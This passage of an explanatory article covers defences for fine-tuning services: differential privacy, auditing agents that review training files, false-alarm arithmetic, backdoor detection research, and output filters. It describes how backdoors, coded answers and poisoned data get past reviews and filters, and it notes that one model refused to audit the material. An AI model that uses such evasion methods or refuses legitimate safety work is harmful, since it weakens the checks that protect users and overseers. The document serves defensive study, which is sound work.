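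for any two files $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and for any set of possible models $S$. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less one example can matter. Changing $k$ examples can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Suppose the chance of getting a model that praises the bank is 1 percent without the stranger's letter. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the letter could raise it to at most 1.1 percent. But the same limit applies to each of the customer's own letters. If neutral text would give a 1 percent chance of a model that signs off with "Yours", ten of her letters could raise it to at most 2.7 percent, so personalization would almost always fail. In a file of 2,000 letters, the same $\varepsilon$ would still limit the effect of one stranger's letter, while the customer's letters together would have more than enough influence.

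A larger $\varepsilon$ would allow the model to learn from ten letters, at least in principle, but the usual training method runs into a further difficulty. It shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and then adds random noise:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \frac{\eta}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the update, $z$ is a list of random numbers, one for each adjustable weight, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The small adapter described earlier has 40,960 weights for a single matrix, so $z$ has a typical length of about 202. If $\sigma$ is 1, the noise has a length of about $202C$, whereas ten gradients add up to at most $10C$ and two thousand to at most $2{,}000C$. This somewhat exaggerates the damage, because noise in many directions hardly affects the task and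 some of it averages out over time. Even so, relative to the maximum sum of the gradients, the noise is 200 times larger with ten examples than with two thousand.

Shortening the gradients without adding noise would be gentler, but it would no longer guarantee anything. It would also mainly limit the influence of the examples least like the model's own writing, which might include a planted letter but would also include the letters that best show the customer's style.

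### Reviewing the whole job

After training, the provider can compare the training file with what the model learned. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read examples, get a summary of the entire file, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a test of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

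The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five benign jobs, running it 20 times on each job with each set of tools. They had trained all the models through OpenAI's service, and every attack had evaded the existing defenses. The attacks included data that taught the model a code, insecure programs with and without a trigger, a file in which only 1 percent of the examples were harmful, and lists of numbers written by a misaligned model.

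| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and a test adapted to the file | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
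| All of these, plus code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test worked poorly because many of the altered models behave normally unless a request resembles their training data. An agent that has read that data can write requests that resemble it. For example, it might notice that all the suspicious answers follow an unusual instruction, and repeat the harmful requests with that instruction in front. It could also learn a code from a few examples and use it to question the model.

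With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The summary allowed it to find the few harmful examples in a large file. The agent had the least success with the number lists, which contain no visible sign of what a model learns from them.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because five honest jobs with 20 reviews each give only 100 honest reviews, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. The small sample probably also explains the odd 4.2 percent in the table, since a few high ratings for honest jobs can force a stricter cutoff that excludes many correct detections. Egler and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen review of an attack received a higher rating than a randomly chosen review of an honest job. By that measure, the full set of tools scored 0.811, and the set with only the file, questions and the adapted test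 scored higher, at 0.865.

Some of the false alarms had good reasons. A model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. A model trained on Alpaca lost some of its safeguards, as in other experiments with that dataset. The agent also gave high ratings to a job with data on proteins and disease because it mistook the data for false medical information. Only this last case was plainly a mistake. The first two were accidental failures that a provider might want to know about, even though the customer did nothing wrong.

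The researchers ran the review ten times, then had a second agent read the conclusions, check the records and investigate further if necessary. For agents that used only the training file and questions to the models, this raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 percent.

With the same two tools and 1 percent false alarms, the agent detected 20.3 percent of attacks when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.6 percent when it ran on OpenAI's o3. The researchers couldn't use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date. But attackers can adapt, for example by adding examples meant to confuse the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, though they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

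### How often a flag is right

If attacks are rare, even an accurate review will flag mostly honest jobs. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 personalization jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its review detects 90 percent of attacks with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It will flag 9 of the malicious jobs and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged jobs will be malicious.

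If $b$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

| Malicious jobs among 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
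| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few attackers. But a provider would have to review at least about 3,000 separate honest jobs without a false alarm to confirm, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1 percent.

A second review of the flagged jobs could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about eight attackers and one honest customer flagged. But the mistakes are probably related, because an honest customer's file that weakens refusals is likely to look dangerous to both reviewers.

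Rejecting every flagged job would turn away about 11 honest customers for each attacker, so a milder response makes more sense for most flags. The provider could test the model more thoroughly or repair its refusals with a safety example, as Zhang and colleagues did. An honest customer would lose little from the repair and might even benefit.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 56.2 percent chance of detection, and the attempts were independent, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of three jobs would go undetected. The provider can prevent this by closing the account after the first detection, but most flags are wrong, so it needs to be confident that the flag is correct before closing the account.

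Reviews also add to the cost of training, proportionally more for small files. Egler and colleagues put the cost of a simple review at about $1, less than 1 percent of the $120 they paid for an average training job. For Yoon's cheapest attack, the review would cost ten times as much as the training. Reviewing all 10,000 jobs in the example would cost about $10,000, or $1,100 for each attacker caught.

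### Testing and searching the finished model

Yoon's altered models should have been easy to catch at this stage. They had no trigger and complied with more than half of a standard set of harmful requests, yet the researchers could still use all four through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's tests of finished models may not have covered preference tuning, since it described them in its guide to supervised fine-tuning, or the limit for blocking a model may have been too generous. A stricter version of an ordinary safety test could probably have stopped these models.

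A provider can compare the fine-tuned model with the original to find backdoors and other hidden behavior that such tests miss. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a way to find what fine-tuning added without using any of the training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behavior in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits learned from another model's output.

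*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on a range of backdoors. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably bring out the backdoor. A companion post from the same project, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes triggers as subtle as a request written in youthful slang, and backdoored models trained to have the same activations as clean ones. An attacker needs control of the training to match the activations, so a customer who can only upload a file couldn't do it directly.

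Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to the situation that sets it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether adding an activation vector that pushes a model toward normal behavior could disable a backdoor without finding the trigger. The tests covered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights and used a vector built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect sleeper agents. The vector worked no better than random ones, and no single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without ruining the models.

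A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would have less need for such a vector. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. A provider that checked a repair only with such tests might not notice that the model could no longer write properly.

### Filtering the answers

Once people are using the model, the provider can have another model check each answer and block the harmful ones. Unlike with tests before release, the provider doesn't need to guess a backdoor's trigger, because the filter checks the answer whenever a user sets the backdoor off. The filter also works the same way whether the harm comes from an attack or an accident.

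The filter leaves the model itself unchanged, however. If a filter blocked 90 percent of GPT-4o's harmful answers, the attack success rate would fall from about 12 to 1 percent for the original model and from 59 to 6 percent for Yoon's version. Attacks on the altered model would still succeed about five times as often, and an attacker could keep rewording requests until an answer got past the filter.

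Some attacks also hide the harm from the filter. Two of the attacks in Egler's test taught the model to answer in code, one of which looked like verse. The reviewing agent could learn the code from the training file, but a filter that checks only one answer at a time lacks that information unless the provider passes on what the earlier review found.

Another approach is to have the original model write the beginning of each answer and the fine-tuned model continue it. If the original starts with a refusal, the fine-tuned model may carry on refusing. This wouldn't protect against a model that has learned to start with a refusal and then help anyway. Yoon and colleagues note that both approaches require the provider to run an extra model, which raises the cost of serving answers.

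Like the fixed safety limit for stored memories, an ordinary safety filter would let the praise for a bank through. Combining safeguards can fill some of these gaps, depending on which ones the provider combines. Li and colleagues paired defenses with attacks from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defense designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Limiting who can fine-tune

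A provider can avoid some risks by restricting the service, for example by requiring customers to prove their identity. That would make it harder for a banned attacker to return with a new account, but it wouldn't prevent a planted-data attack, because the customer in that case is honest.

Limits on file size are not much use. An attacker can easily write more than ten examples, so requiring more would mostly inconvenience people with little data. A provider could drop preference tuning, but customers would lose an obvious way to reduce over-refusal. Offering only older models limits how much harm an altered model can do, but makes the service less useful.

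Companies other than OpenAI also offered fine-tuning of closed models. Egler and colleagues cite 2024 documentation for fine-tuning Google's Gemini models and for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's AI platform, Bedrock. They also cite a July 2025 Microsoft page about safety evaluations for fine-tuned models, a feature then in preview.

OpenAI is now ending its own self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

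| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model on the platform |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining active customers |

The notice gives no reason for the closure. Yoon and colleagues had attacked the service a month before the first step of the closure, but the timing alone is not evidence of a connection. OpenAI's general policy allows it to retire models faster than usual when safety or compliance requires it, but the fine-tuning notice doesn't refer to that policy.

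The closure stops new training jobs, but models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. The company set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, but did not list fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini for that date. Someone who removed the refusals from one of those last three models in April could still be using it in December, unless OpenAI had noticed and shut it down.

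Customers who still want to fine-tune a model can go to another provider or train an open model themselves. If they train it on their own machines, no provider will screen the file, test the result or filter the answers.
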